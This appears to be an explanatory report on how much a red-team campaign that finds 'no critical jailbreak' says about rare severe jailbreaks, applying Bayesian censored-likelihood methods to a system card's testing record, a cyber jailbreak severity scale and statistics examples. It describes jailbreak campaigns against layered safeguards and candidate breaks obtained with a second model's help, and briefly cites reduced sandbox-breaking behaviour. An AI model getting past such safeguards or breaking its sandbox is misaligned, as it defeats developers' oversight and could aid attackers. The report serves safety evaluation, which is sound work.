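# Red-team campaigns that find no severe failure: censored evaluation data and the posterior probability of rare jailbreaks

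## What a campaign that finds no severe failure leaves on record

Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. Developers of large language models use it to test their safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks such as cyberattacks. The testers may be employees, outside contractors or other AI models, and a campaign is a bounded stretch of their work. They look for jailbreaks, which are inputs or procedures that get an AI system to give help its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across many harmful tasks.

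Red-team campaigns often end without a serious finding. The developer then publishes a statement such as "no critical jailbreak found", and customers, regulators and the developer's own managers have to decide how much to conclude from it. This is a null result, a report that the campaign found no failure at or above some severity threshold c. Readers learn that every finding lay below c but not how far below, and they learn nothing about failures the testers missed. Statisticians call a value censored when they know only the range it lies in, and they have methods for learning from such values. The question is whether those methods can turn a null result into an upper limit on the rate of severe jailbreaks, and under what assumptions.

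### Updating on a null result

Bayesian inference suits this problem because it treats finding nothing as an observation like any other. It starts from a prior, the probability an assessor gives each possible state of affairs before seeing the record. The likelihood is the probability of the record under each of those states. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one gives the posterior, the probability the assessor should give each state after seeing the record.

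Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has a severe jailbreak, and that the planned campaign would find it 60% of the time if it were there. Imagine 100 such models. Twenty have a severe jailbreak, and the campaign finds it in 12 of them and misses it in 8. The other 80 have none, so (leaving false alarms aside) the campaign comes back empty on all 80. A null result turns up 88 times, and in 8 of those cases a severe jailbreak is there all the same:

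P(jailbreak | null result) = (0.20 × 0.40) / (0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 1) ≈ 0.09

The likelihoods in this sum are 0.40 and 1, and the null result lowers the assessor's probability from 20% to about 9%. A weak campaign, with only a 10% chance of finding a severe jailbreak, would lead to the same published statement, word for word, if it also found none. The posterior would then be 0.18 / 0.98, or about 18%, so the assessor would have learned almost nothing.

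### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Evaluators need a definition of "severe" before they can count severe failures. Anthropic points out that some jailbreaks unblock only minor undesirable behaviour while others unblock a wide range of harmful outputs, and that there is no agreed framework for describing the difference. A developer who tells a government that someone has jailbroken its model could therefore be reporting a minor problem or an emergency. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, the company says it has begun writing a common standard with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

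The early draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS), covers only cybersecurity. It has five levels, which run from CJS-0 to CJS-4. The bottom level is "None or Informational", and the four above it are Low, Medium, High and Critical. A reviewer scores each jailbreak on four axes.

- Capability gain is the distance between what the jailbreak gives an attacker and what the attacker's existing tools already gave. The top score of 4 goes to output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds experts up, with severe consequences if misused. A zero here ends the scoring, and the finding is Informational.
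- Breadth is the number of distinct targets, tasks or attack types on which the same technique works. A technique that works on one vulnerability only scores 0.
- Ease of weaponisation covers the effort and skill that an attacker who already knows the technique needs to produce a working attack. Less effort means a higher score.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public technique gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.

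The sum of the four scores determines an initial level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. They may raise it, for instance, because one output is dangerous enough by itself, because no fix is available in the near term, or because the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with other unfixed jailbreaks.

A result of "below critical" can cover findings of very different severity. Anthropic intends the scale to be exponential, with each level several times more serious than the one beneath, but gives no exact multiple. If the multiple were four, a High finding would be sixteen times as serious as a Low one, and a statement that nothing reached Critical would not distinguish between them. Averaging the level numbers would also badly understate the more serious findings.

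The score also depends on factors outside the model, such as what other tools can find. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell at that time would have scored high on capability gain, since Anthropic assumes that no other tool could then find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw, even though the model's behavior is identical. Null results from different years therefore reflect different thresholds.

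The scale also scores discoverability, so a jailbreak that only months of expert work could uncover gets no points on that axis and ranks below an equally powerful one that anybody could stumble on. This is sensible for deciding what to fix first, but it means that "no critical jailbreak" partly reflects how hard jailbreaks are to find. A powerful, well-hidden jailbreak is therefore more likely to exist despite that result than a lay reader would suppose. If somebody later published the hidden technique, its discoverability score would go from the bottom of the axis to the top, even though the model hadn't changed.

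### The testing record for Claude Fable 5.1

A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model's tests at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, is a good example of a null result because it reports more than the absence of a severe failure. Fable 5.1 is the general-access version of a model. The other version, Claude Mythos 5.1, has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. For cybersecurity, Fable 5.1 has two layers of filtering. A probe reads the model's internal activations and screens all traffic, and a second AI model then examines whatever the probe flags and helps decide whether to block it. The testers attacked the model and both filters together.

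Anthropic's summary of the outcome is: "We have not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". The testing behind it came from several teams.

| Tester | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs (contractor) | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | No working end-to-end exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, no universal jailbreak, 11 candidate breaks across four tasks |
| 10a Labs (contractor) | Over 6,700 automated and manual prompts | No output that an attacker could weaponise |
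| Gray Swan, code scenarios | Automated attacker, 24 scenarios | No working exploit |
| Gray Swan, chat queries | Automated attacker, 100 harmful and 100 dual-use queries | Useful information on 2 dual-use queries, failure on the other 198 |
| Anthropic's internal test | Automated attacker limited to 400 calls, eight runs per model | Robustness comparable to Claude Fable 5 |

("Dual-use" means useful to attackers and defenders alike.)

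The 11 candidate breaks are the closest the record comes to a positive finding. Trajectory Labs reported them, and Anthropic reviewed the transcripts. In one, the model had identified and patched a vulnerability, which Anthropic's policy permits. Anthropic concluded that its policy also allowed the individual requests in the other ten. Six of those ten sessions produced no working exploit. The other four did, but only with help from a second, less capable model, which supplied the critical steps each time. Anthropic expects less capable models to produce comparable results unaided, but reports no experiment in the card to support this.

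The developer judged that none of the 11 was a severe failure and explained why in unusual detail. It did not place any of them on its severity scale, because it argued that the model had done nothing its policy forbids. The rule against lowering a computed level gives no protection here, since no level had been computed. The card also does not report whether Trajectory Labs thinks the review got its findings right. An outside reader may well find Anthropic's account persuasive, particularly since the safeguards blocked the requests that did state the harmful objective, but the reader is relying on the developer's judgement of its own product.

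Policy can also change between models. Users at every access level may use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic introduced this permission with Claude Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5 did not have it at launch. The same output could count as a failure for Fable 5 but as permitted behavior for Fable 5.1. Two null results are comparable only if both campaigns used the same definition of failure.

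This wording is close to standard at Anthropic. The Fable 5.1 card repeats the statement for Fable 5 and Opus 5, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, includes it with only a hyphen added, bringing the total to four models. The sentence could be the same after seven hours of testing or seven thousand, so the details of the testing effort matter much more than the sentence does.

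Anthropic has also made a comparative claim about Claude Fable 5.2, which followed on 9 November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the new model blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as the previous model's. Any uncertainty about the earlier model therefore carries over to the new one. If Fable 5.1 had an undiscovered severe jailbreak, an equally robust model could have one too.

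The Fable 5.1 record supplies three thresholds, several measures of effort and a handful of milder findings. Anthropic reports no critical jailbreak, while Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak and obtained no working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. These thresholds overlap but are not equivalent. A universal jailbreak that yielded nothing beyond what public tools offer would be Informational on the CJS scale, while a narrow technique could still reach Critical if reviewers raised its level because of one exceptionally dangerous output. An assessor has to choose one of the three as c and use it throughout.

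There is also a gap between the tasks and the threshold. Each of the contractor's tasks required testers to reproduce an exploit for a publicly documented vulnerability, which makes testing safe and gives a clear criterion of success. But by the reasoning in the Log4Shell example, success on one old, well-known flaw would show little capability gain, and a technique that worked only on that flaw would score 0 for breadth. Such a success would be more a warning sign of a severe jailbreak than an instance of one, and someone would still have to test how widely the technique worked.

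The record lacks a set of independent trials, meaning attempts that can be counted separately, which a statistician would want. The campaign made over 6,500 requests in 74 hours, or about one every 41 seconds. Requests sent at that pace within a session build on one another, and a tester pursuing an approach that cannot work may send hundreds that all fail for the same reason. The sample size is 6,500 if each request counts as a trial, 74 if each hour does, and 1 if the whole campaign does, and the raw totals do not settle which is right.

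The published record also omits the exact scores, so readers can't tell whether the 11 candidates scored, say, CJS-0 and CJS-1 or mostly CJS-3. The lower scores would be more reassuring. The card also doesn't give the chance that the campaign missed a severe failure, which largely determined the result of the small calculation above. A miss can happen because the testers never found the right approach, or because they did and whoever scored the result failed to recognise it as severe.

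### Existence, time to find and rate

People tend to read "no critical jailbreak found" as an answer to whichever question they had in mind. There are at least three such questions, and the same evidence bears on each very differently.

Whether a severe jailbreak exists depends on every input that anyone could give the system. A single example would prove that one exists. A finite search that finds none can make its existence less likely, as in the drop from 20% to 9%, but cannot rule it out. Anthropic describes jailbreaking Fable 5.1's safeguards as "extremely difficult, though not impossible", and does not expect its filters to be perfectly robust.

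The time it takes to find a severe jailbreak, measured in hours or requests, depends as much on the kind of searcher as on the model. In Trajectory Labs' campaign, one contracted team went about 74 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. A larger group with other ideas could be faster or slower. People can also disagree about whether a jailbreak has been found. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that someone claimed a jailbreak of Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic replied that it was not a real one.

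The severe-failure rate, written θ, describes how often severe failures occur in use. It is the probability that one trial, drawn in a stated way, produces a failure at or above c. How the trial is drawn has to be stated because it determines which rate θ refers to. The rate per conversation among ordinary customers, the rate per conversation among determined criminals, and the rate per request in a red-team session are three different quantities.

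These answers can differ widely. Suppose a severe jailbreak exists and would take a skilled team 500 hours to find. Until someone finds it, θ among ordinary users may be practically zero. If the finder posts it online, thousands of people may use it within a week, and θ jumps although the model is unchanged. Or suppose a system fails severely on one ordinary request in a million and handles ten million requests a day. It produces about ten severe failures daily, yet a random sample of 6,500 of those requests has a more than 99% chance of containing none.

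Anthropic does publish a rate elsewhere in the Fable 5.1 card. On a standard set of harmful requests in seven languages, the model responded harmlessly 94.67% of the time, with an error margin of 0.73 percentage points, when tested through the programming interface without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). This figure has a denominator and an error margin because the testers sent a defined set of prompts and graded every response. But they tested the model without the extra safeguards that protect it in production, and Anthropic's deliberately conservative grading also flagged responses that discouraged the harmful act but included procedural detail. The remaining 5.33% is a rate of failures of all sizes in a less protected system, so it does not estimate θ for critical jailbreaks.

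Of the three questions, the contractors' work bears most directly on time to find, because it recorded hours and requests. Inferring whether a severe failure exists also requires an estimate of how likely the search was to succeed. Estimating θ requires that and more, because red-teamers choose requests they hope will break the system, while θ in deployment depends on the requests users actually send.

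## Write the likelihood of a score known only by its side of a threshold

An assessor can build a likelihood even from a record like the one for Fable 5.1, which gives no exact scores. Let S be the severity of one trial's outcome, and let the distribution function F(s) be the probability that S is no higher than s. The slope of F is the density f(s), which is high where outcomes cluster and low where they are rare. F depends on an unknown quantity, such as the average severity, that the assessor wants to learn about.

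Each trial contributes one factor to the likelihood, which is the probability of what the testers recorded about it. If the trials are independent, the factors multiply. An exact score x contributes the density f(x). A score that the testers recorded only as "below c" could have been any value up to c, so it contributes the total probability of those values, F(c). The other cases follow in the same way. *Issues in Modelling*, a chapter in The BUGS Book, a guide to the BUGS software for Bayesian analysis, gives the same rules.

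| What the testers recorded | Name | Factor in the likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly x | Uncensored | f(x) |
| Below c | Left-censored | F(c) |
| At least c | Right-censored | 1 − F(c) |
| Between a and b | Interval-censored | F(b) − F(a) |
| Exactly x, on a list that omits every score of c or more | Truncated | f(x) / F(c) |

"Left" and "right" refer to the side of the limit where the hidden value lies. On a scale with whole levels, such as the CJS scale, a finding at level c counts as severe, so F(c) must mean the probability of a level strictly below c. The severe-failure rate θ equals 1 − F(c) on both continuous and whole-level scales.

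The best-known model of this kind comes from the economist James Tobin's 1958 study of household spending on durable goods. *Tobit at Fifty* (Enami and Mullahy, 2008) ranks the study among the most important papers in the methods of health economics. *Tobit Models* (Amemiya, 1982) explains that some of Tobin's 735 households had spent nothing, and that a smooth density cannot produce a pile of observations at exactly zero. Tobin supposed that each household has an underlying inclination to spend, observed only when it is positive. A household that bought something contributes a density to the likelihood, and one that bought nothing contributes the probability that its inclination was zero or less. Red-team data have the same pile at zero because most trials produce no failure. This causes no difficulty for F(c), which includes a trial without a failure as one more outcome below c.

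### Truncation

*Truncated or Censored Data*, a chapter in the manual for Stan, another Bayesian program, calls data censored if the number of hidden values is known and truncated if it is not. Suppose a developer publishes a list of jailbreaks that scored below c, and outsiders don't know how many it left off. The listed scores are truncated data, so the likelihood divides each score's density by F(c) to make the total probability of scores below c equal to one.

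An example in *Limited Dependent Variables*, a chapter of an econometrics textbook, shows the value of knowing how much of the data is missing. In 1987 the New York Post reported that households with incomes of at least $100,000 had an average income of $142,000 and made up 2% of American households. Assuming that incomes are lognormal (their logarithms follow a bell curve), the chapter derives an average of $25,554 for all households, close to the official figure of about $25,000. Without the 2%, there would have been one equation for two unknowns, and very different curves would have fitted equally well. The calculation also relied on a good guess about the shape of the curve. Economists have a great deal of income data to inform that guess, but assessors have far less to go on for the severity of jailbreaks.

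### A record that fits both sides of the threshold

Everything in the table assumes that the record settles which side of c the score was on. A null result from a real campaign does not settle it, because the testers may have missed a severe failure. The probability of the record is then a weighted sum over the two sides:

P(record) = P(record | below) × F(c) + P(record | above) × (1 − F(c))

P(record | below) is the probability that the testers would write this record if the true score were below c, and P(record | above) is the probability that they would write it if the true score were c or more.

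If these two probabilities are 1 and 0, the sum is F(c), the likelihood of a left-censored score. If they are 0 and 1, it is 1 − F(c), the likelihood of a right-censored score. If both equal the same constant k, the sum is k for any F. Multiplying a likelihood by a constant does not change the posterior, so such a record gives no information about severity.

For a null result, assume that the testers never raise a false alarm and that they recognise and record a severe failure with probability d. The two probabilities are then 1 and 1 − d, and the factor for one trial is:

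P(nothing severe recorded) = (1 − θ) + (1 − d)θ = 1 − dθ

With perfect detection, the likelihood is 1 − θ, as in ordinary left-censoring. With d = 0, it is 1 for every θ, so the assessor learns nothing from the trial. The earlier example of 100 models used the same formula but treated each whole campaign as one trial, giving 1 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.88, which matches the 88 null results. If testers are better at spotting spectacular failures than borderline ones, d is the average detection probability over the severe failures that occur.

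For n independent trials with the same θ and d, the likelihood of a null result is (1 − dθ)ⁿ. If θ is 1% and the campaign has 100 trials, testers with d = 1 would find no severe failure 37% of the time, testers with d = 0.6 would find none 55% of the time, and testers with d = 0.1 would find none 90% of the time.

The likelihood depends on d and θ only through their product. A severe-failure rate θ of 1% with d = 0.6 gives the same likelihood as a rate of 6% with d = 0.1. No number of additional trials that find no severe failure can distinguish the two, so evidence about d has to come from outside the null result.

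False alarms slightly weaken a null result. If testers wrongly record a severe failure in a fraction a of the trials that had none, the factor becomes (1 − a)(1 − θ) + (1 − d)θ. When a equals d, testers flag trials with and without severe failures equally often, so θ drops out and the record provides no evidence about it.

Medical statisticians use the same formula for patients who were well when a study ended. Some of these patients are cured, and the others have not relapsed yet. *Bayesian inference and cure rate modeling for event history data* (2023) uses a model in which a fraction p₀ of patients is cured and an uncured patient stays well until time t with probability S(t). A patient who is still well at time t therefore contributes the factor p₀ + (1 − p₀)S(t) to the likelihood. This equals 1 − dθ, where θ = 1 − p₀ is the uncured fraction and d = 1 − S(t) is the probability that an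 uncured patient would have relapsed by then.

Uncertainty about detection carries through to the final estimate. The BUGS Book gives an example involving 2,044 women and the link between a herpes virus and cervical cancer. All the women had an inaccurate test for the virus, and 115 also had an accurate one. The inaccurate test missed an estimated 44% of true exposures among women without cancer and 24% among women with it. Taking the inaccurate test at face value gave an estimate of 0.45 for the strength of the link on a logarithmic scale, with a 95% interval from 0.27 to 0.63. Allowing for the test's errors gave an estimate of 0.62, with an interval from −0.09 to 1.35. The second interval is four times as wide and includes zero, which would mean no link.

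### A worked example with five scores

Suppose red-teamers score the severity of five failures with a method that cannot measure anything above 10. Three failures score 2, 3 and 5, and the other two are recorded as "at least 10". Suppose also that severity follows an exponential distribution, so failures become rarer as severity rises. Its density is λe^(−λx), the chance of exceeding x is e^(−λx), and the average severity is 1/λ. The unknown λ is the rate at which that chance falls as x increases, so a lower λ means more severe failures.

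The likelihood is the product of three densities and two probabilities of reaching 10:

λe^(−2λ) × λe^(−3λ) × λe^(−5λ) × e^(−10λ) × e^(−10λ) = λ³e^(−30λ)

A Gamma prior, proportional to λ^(a−1)e^(−bλ) with a and b chosen by the assessor, is convenient here because multiplying it by the likelihood gives another Gamma distribution. The new distribution has parameters a + 3 and b + 30, so its mean is (a + 3)/(b + 30). As a and b approach zero, the prior becomes flat in the logarithm of λ and the mean approaches 3/30, or 0.10. A prior flat in λ itself would give 4/30, or about 0.13. Putting 0.10 into the formula for exceeding 10 gives e^(−1), or about 0.37.

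There are two tempting shortcuts, which are to drop the awkward readings or to enter them as exactly 10.

| Treatment of the two high readings | Likelihood | Mean λ | Chance of exceeding 10, from the mean λ | The same chance, averaged over the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10 (correct) | λ³e^(−30λ) | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Dropped | λ³e^(−10λ) | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Exactly 10 | λ⁵e^(−30λ) | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

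Dropping the readings makes a severe failure look about seven times rarer than it should, and entering them as exactly 10 halves the estimated chance. The last column is higher throughout because it allows for uncertainty about λ, and a λ below the estimate raises the chance more than a λ equally far above it lowers the chance. With only five scores, the correct treatment puts λ between 0.02 and 0.24 with 95% probability, so the chance of exceeding 10 could be anywhere from 9% to 81%.

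The same errors arise with curves other than the exponential. Amemiya shows that ordinary regression on data like Tobin's is biased whether the analyst keeps the zeros or drops them. According to *Limited Dependent Variables*, discarding the readings at the limit "just trades the censoring problem for the truncation problem".

Truncation is the harder of the two problems. Suppose the scores 2, 3 and 5 came from a list that leaves out anything of 10 or more, with no count of the omissions. Each density must then be divided by 1 − e^(−10λ). The likelihood peaks at a λ of about 0.21, where the chance of exceeding 10 is 12%. But when λ is close to zero, and almost every failure exceeds 10, the likelihood is still about 60% of its peak. The list is therefore very weak evidence against most failures being severe. Knowing that exactly two scores are missing would rule that out, because the likelihood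 would then be λ³e^(−30λ), which falls to zero as λ does.

An assessor could also use only which side of 10 each score falls on. Three of the five failures scored below 10 and two did not, so the likelihood is F(10)³ × (1 − F(10))², which peaks when the chance of reaching 10 is 2/5. This method needs no assumption about the shape of the curve, but it gives no estimate for any other threshold and discards the exact scores of 2, 3 and 5.

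Dropping the two readings would be right if a disk failure had destroyed two of the five scores before anyone read them. A disk failure is equally likely to destroy a low score and a high one, so the probability of losing a score is some constant k on both sides of 10. By the general formula, each lost score contributes k, the likelihood is k²λ³e^(−10λ), and k cancels. The correct estimates are then 0.30 for λ and 0.05 for the chance of exceeding 10. An assessor who sees the scores 2, 3 and 5 and a note that two are missing should therefore put the chance of exceeding 10 at 5% if a disk failure destroyed the two scores, and at 37% if they are missing because they exceeded 10.

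*Censoring*, a course page from the University of British Columbia, gives an example with invented numbers based on the Chernobyl disaster. Ten workers carry radiation meters into a nuclear plant, and a true average above 1.5 roentgens per second would mean that the reactor core is open. The meters cannot show more than 1.1, and seven of the ten show exactly that. The average reading is 1.01, but it could never have reached 1.5, however strong the radiation was. Treating the seven readings as "at least 1.1" in the likelihood gives a 90% probability that the true average is above 1.5. The simulation that generated the data used a true average of 5.6.

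### Detection limits and substituted values

Chemists often have the opposite problem, because their instruments cannot measure very low concentrations. Many substitute a value such as half the detection limit and treat it as a measurement. *Administrative Censoring in Ecological Analyses of Autism and a Bayesian Solution* describes this as a long tradition in environmental health and considers it inferior to a censored likelihood, because it can bias the estimate and always hides some of the uncertainty. *A Distribution-Based Multiple Imputation Method for Handling Bivariate Pesticide Data* (Chen, Quandt and colleagues, 2010) also warns of bias and recommends filling each gap several times with different plausible values. However, *Analyzing lognormal data*, a practical guide for experimenters, recommends substituting the limit divided by √2.

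The two sources disagree less than they seem to. The guide is about experiments in which unmeasurable values are rare, and the autism paper accepts that substitution may do negligible harm when few values are hidden and the limit is low compared with the other values. In a null result, by contrast, every score is below the limit, and the limit is near the top of the scale.

*Attempt of Bayesian Estimation from Left-censored Data* examines chromium in mineral water, where more than half of the samples were below the reporting limit. Substituting half the limit for each of those values gave an average only 12% below the one from a censored likelihood, but a spread (standard deviation) less than half as large. Two other standard methods also gave a small spread, so it is not clear which answer is right. The choice of method would matter a great deal for rare severe failures, because the chance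 of an extreme value depends far more on the spread than on a small change in the average.

### Computing the posterior

The five-score example could be worked out by hand, but more realistic models usually require software. The software can treat the hidden scores in two ways, both of which lead to the same posterior.

One way is to integrate out the hidden scores by replacing each with the probability of its range, as in the calculation above. In Stan this takes one extra line of code, which adds log(1 − F(c)) to the log-likelihood for every score recorded only as "at least c", or log F(c) for every score recorded only as "below c". If c isn't known exactly, Stan can estimate it too.

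The other way is data augmentation, which treats each hidden score as one more unknown and draws values for it at random. *Censored Regression with Serially Correlated Errors* (2023) credits the method to Tanner and Wong, among others. For the five scores it works like this:

1. Start with any value of λ, say 0.10.
2. Draw the two hidden scores from the exponential distribution, allowing only values of at least 10. When λ is 0.10, these draws average 20.
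3. Pretend that all five scores are exact and draw a new λ from the resulting posterior. If both hidden scores came out as 20, the total is 50 and the mean of that posterior is 5/50, or 0.10.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new λ, repeat thousands of times and keep every λ.

After analysts discard the early values of λ, the rest follow the correct posterior, which has a mean of 0.10. Entering the readings as exactly 10 gives a different answer because it fixes the hidden scores at their lowest possible value. Data augmentation lets those scores vary over their whole range, so the posterior for λ reflects the uncertainty about them. The method is still in regular use. For example, *Bayesian fusion forests for heterogeneous treatment effects on survival* (2026) ends each round of its computation by drawing a new survival time for every patient whose exact time is unknown.

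The BUGS Book compares data augmentation and integration on nine chickens weighed on a scale that stops at 8. Three chickens weigh 6, three weigh 7, and three weigh at least 8. Treating the last three as exactly 8 gives an average of 7. Data augmentation gives 7.193 and integration gives 7.192, a difference due only to random sampling. Integration is faster, but data augmentation also works when there is no usable formula for F.

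JAGS, a program similar to BUGS, can mishandle censored scores even when the posterior is correct. Qi, Zhou and Plummer (2020) found in *A Note on Bayesian Modeling Specification of Censored Data in JAGS* that its built-in function for censored data estimates the unknowns properly. But when JAGS computes how well a model fits, it gives every censored observation a likelihood of 1, as if the observation did not exist. Someone using that measure of fit to choose between two severity curves would ignore most of a null result. The paper's remedy is to enter each censored score as a yes-or-no outcome with probability F(c), which amounts to integrating out the unknown score.

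The flat prior also fails when a record has no exact scores and no high readings. If n failures all scored below 10, the likelihood is (1 − e^(−10λ))ⁿ, which keeps rising as λ grows, so under the flat limit of the Gamma prior the posterior probabilities cannot add up to one. Neither method of computation can fix this, and the assessor has to choose a prior that contains some information.

### Graded bands and minimum scores

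Many scores that look exact are rounded, so each one represents a band of values. If a reviewer rounds to whole numbers, a 3 means a score between 2.5 and 3.5. Stan's *Bayesian Measurement Error Model* treats rounded measurements this way. Using the band instead of the density hardly matters when the band is narrow. In the five-score example, with λ at 0.10, it changes a score's factor in the likelihood by about 0.04%.

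The levels of the CJS scale are much wider bands, and the simplest approach is to give each level its own probability, from p₀ for Informational to p₄ for Critical. A High finding contributes a factor of p₃ to the likelihood, and a finding that could be Low or Medium contributes p₁ + p₂. If an assessor accepts that none of the 11 candidate breaks Trajectory Labs reported was Critical, knows nothing more about their levels, and treats them as independent, they contribute (1 − p₄)¹¹. Here p₄ is the chance that a candidate break is Critical, not the chance that a trial produces a Critical break.

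The level that reviewers calculate on Anthropic's scale is also a minimum. A finding calculated as High contributes p₃ once reviewers decide to leave it at High. Until then it may still end up as Critical, so with c set at Critical it could fall on either side of the threshold. Treating it as right-censored gives p₃ + p₄. This assumes that findings that end up Critical are as likely to have been calculated as High as findings that end up High. If they are not, each probability needs its own weight, as in the general formula.

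Minimum scores are probably common in jailbreak testing, because testers record what they managed to do, not everything the technique could do. A tester who stops after one success has shown only that the technique works at least once. In the five-score example, treating the score of 5 as exact gives a mean rate of 0.10 and a 37% chance of exceeding 10. Treating it as a band from 5 to 10 gives 0.093 and 39%. Treating it as "at least 5" lowers the rate to 0.067 and raises the chance to 51%.

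The same reasoning applies to counts that a report leaves out. Qi and colleagues studied a lung inflammation that some cancer drugs cause. Medical journals limit article length, so many trial reports list only side effects common enough to pass some cutoff. A trial whose report omits the inflammation may still have had cases, so its factor in the likelihood is the probability of a count no higher than the cutoff.

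A red-team report might likewise list only the types of failure that occurred in more than five of 1,000 sessions. A type with a rate of 1% would be missing from the list about 7% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.3% about 92% of the time. If the red team fixed the cutoff before seeing the results, a type's absence from the list is good evidence against a rate of 1% and almost none against a rate of 0.3%.

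## Check whether stopping, patching or reporting depended on the results

In the five-score example, two missing scores led to very different estimates depending on whether a disk failure had destroyed them or they were too high to measure. The same issue arises in a whole campaign, where somebody decides when to stop testing, whether to fix the model partway through and what to publish. If the results influenced those decisions, the likelihood may have to include the decisions too.

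### When an assessor can ignore the process

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, set out when an analyst may ignore the reason for gaps in the data. A Bayesian analysis needs two conditions. The data must be missing at random, which means that, given everything the analyst did observe, this pattern of gaps was equally probable whatever the missing values were. And the parameter φ that governs the gaps must be distinct from θ, so that knowing one would not change the analyst's prior for the other. In symbols:

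P(gaps | x_obs, x_mis, φ) = P(gaps | x_obs, φ) for every possible x_mis

p(θ, φ) = p(θ) × p(φ)

Data can be "missing at random" even when the gaps are completely predictable. Jaeger (2011), in *Ignorability in Statistical and Probabilistic Inference*, gives the example of a second medical test that patients get only if their first test is positive. The missing second results satisfy the first condition because the first result, which explains them, is in the record. Similarly, a red team that runs a follow-up only after a suspicious first answer can ignore the missing follow-ups, provided it keeps the first answers.

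Heitjan and Rubin (1991), in *Ignorability and Coarse Data*, extended this to coarse data, a term that covers rounded and censored values as well as missing ones. A coarse record gives a set U of values that contains the true value X. The data are coarsened at random if every value in U was equally likely to lead to that record:

P(the record is U | X = x) = k for every possible x in U

The probability of the record is then k × P(X is in U). If k does not depend on θ, it cancels, and the analyst can use P(X is in U) alone, as in the ordinary censored likelihood.

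The Monty Hall puzzle, which Jaeger mentions, shows what happens when k varies. A contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the prize is and never reveals it, opens door 3. The prize is now twice as likely to be behind door 2 as door 1, though many people think the chances are equal. If the prize is behind door 1, the host could have opened either of the other doors and picks door 3 half the time. If it is behind door 2, he has to open door 3. The record of door 3 being opened is therefore twice as probable if the prize is behind door 2.

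A red team that misses some severe failures creates the same imbalance, so the likelihood needed the factor 1 − dθ. The calculations below assume perfect detection (d = 1) to keep the two problems separate. If detection is imperfect, dθ replaces θ.

The second condition can fail too. If a developer schedules short campaigns for models it privately considers weak, the length of a campaign is evidence about θ even before anyone sees the results. Heitjan warns in *Ignorability and Coarse Data: Some Biomedical Examples* (1993) that ignoring a random coarsening process can be seriously misleading, and uses heart transplant data as one example. A transplant cuts short the record of how long a patient would have survived without one. If surgeons operated on the sickest patients first, those patients would have had less time left than those still waiting, and an analysis that ignored the surgeons'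 choices would overestimate survival without a transplant.

### Pratt's voltmeter

In 1962 the statistician John Pratt told a story that Tokdar retells in *Notes 9. The Likelihood Principle*. An engineer measures the voltages of a random sample of electron tubes with a very accurate meter. The readings all lie between 75 and 99 volts, with a mean of 87 and a standard deviation of 4. A statistician uses them to calculate a confidence interval for the true mean, but later notices that the meter only reads up to 100 volts and says that the data need a new analysis. The engineer replies that he has a second meter for higher voltages, and the statistician is relieved. The next day the engineer phones to say that the second meter was broken on the day of the experiment. He would not have waited for a repair, so the statistician again asks for a new analysis. The engineer is astounded, because a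 working second meter would not have changed any of his readings.

The likelihood principle supports the engineer. It holds that all the evidence an experiment gives about an unknown quantity is in the likelihood function. Every tube gave an exact reading, so the likelihood is the product of the tubes' densities f(x), whatever the state of the second meter. Berger and Wolpert (1988) generalize this in *The Likelihood Principle*, where they argue that an analyst can ignore a censoring limit that affected none of the observations.

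The statistician can reply that a 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments, and some of those experiments would include a tube above 100 volts. With the second meter broken, the engineer could have recorded such a tube only as "over 100". The error rate therefore depends on readings that could have occurred, even though none did. The statistician cannot promise 95% without counting them, although the correction would be small here. If the estimates of 87 and 4 are right and voltages follow a bell curve, about one tube in 1,700 exceeds 100 volts, and a sample of 25 would include at least one about 1.4% of the time.

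Statisticians still disagree about the likelihood principle. Allan Birnbaum argued in 1962 that it follows from two ideas that many statisticians already accept. One is that a summary containing all the relevant information can replace the full data. The other is that if a coin toss decides which of two laboratories analyses a sample, only the laboratory that did the work matters. Frequentists, who judge methods by their error rates, dispute the derivation. *67 Years of Cox's (1958) Chestnut* (2025) reprints a passage in which Cox and Mayo argue that a statistician can take account of which instrument was used without accepting that error rates are irrelevant.

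### Stopping at the first find

Suppose one red team plans to make n attempts whatever the results, and another plans to stop at its first severe failure, or after n attempts if it has none. If neither finds a severe failure, both make n attempts and both likelihoods are (1 − θ)ⁿ. The second team's plan to stop early doesn't affect the likelihood, just as the broken meter doesn't in Pratt's example.

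Frequentists get the same answer for both teams here, because finding nothing is the most favourable result under either plan and has the same probability under both. With n = 100, both teams get a 95% upper limit on θ of about 3%. The plans matter to a frequentist only if there is a find, so an assessor with a true null result does not have to settle whether they should matter. Suppose instead that each team finds its first and only severe failure on attempt 100. The likelihood is θ(1 − θ)⁹⁹ for both, but the frequentist upper limit is about 4.7% for the team with the fixed plan and 3.0% for the team that stopped at its first find.

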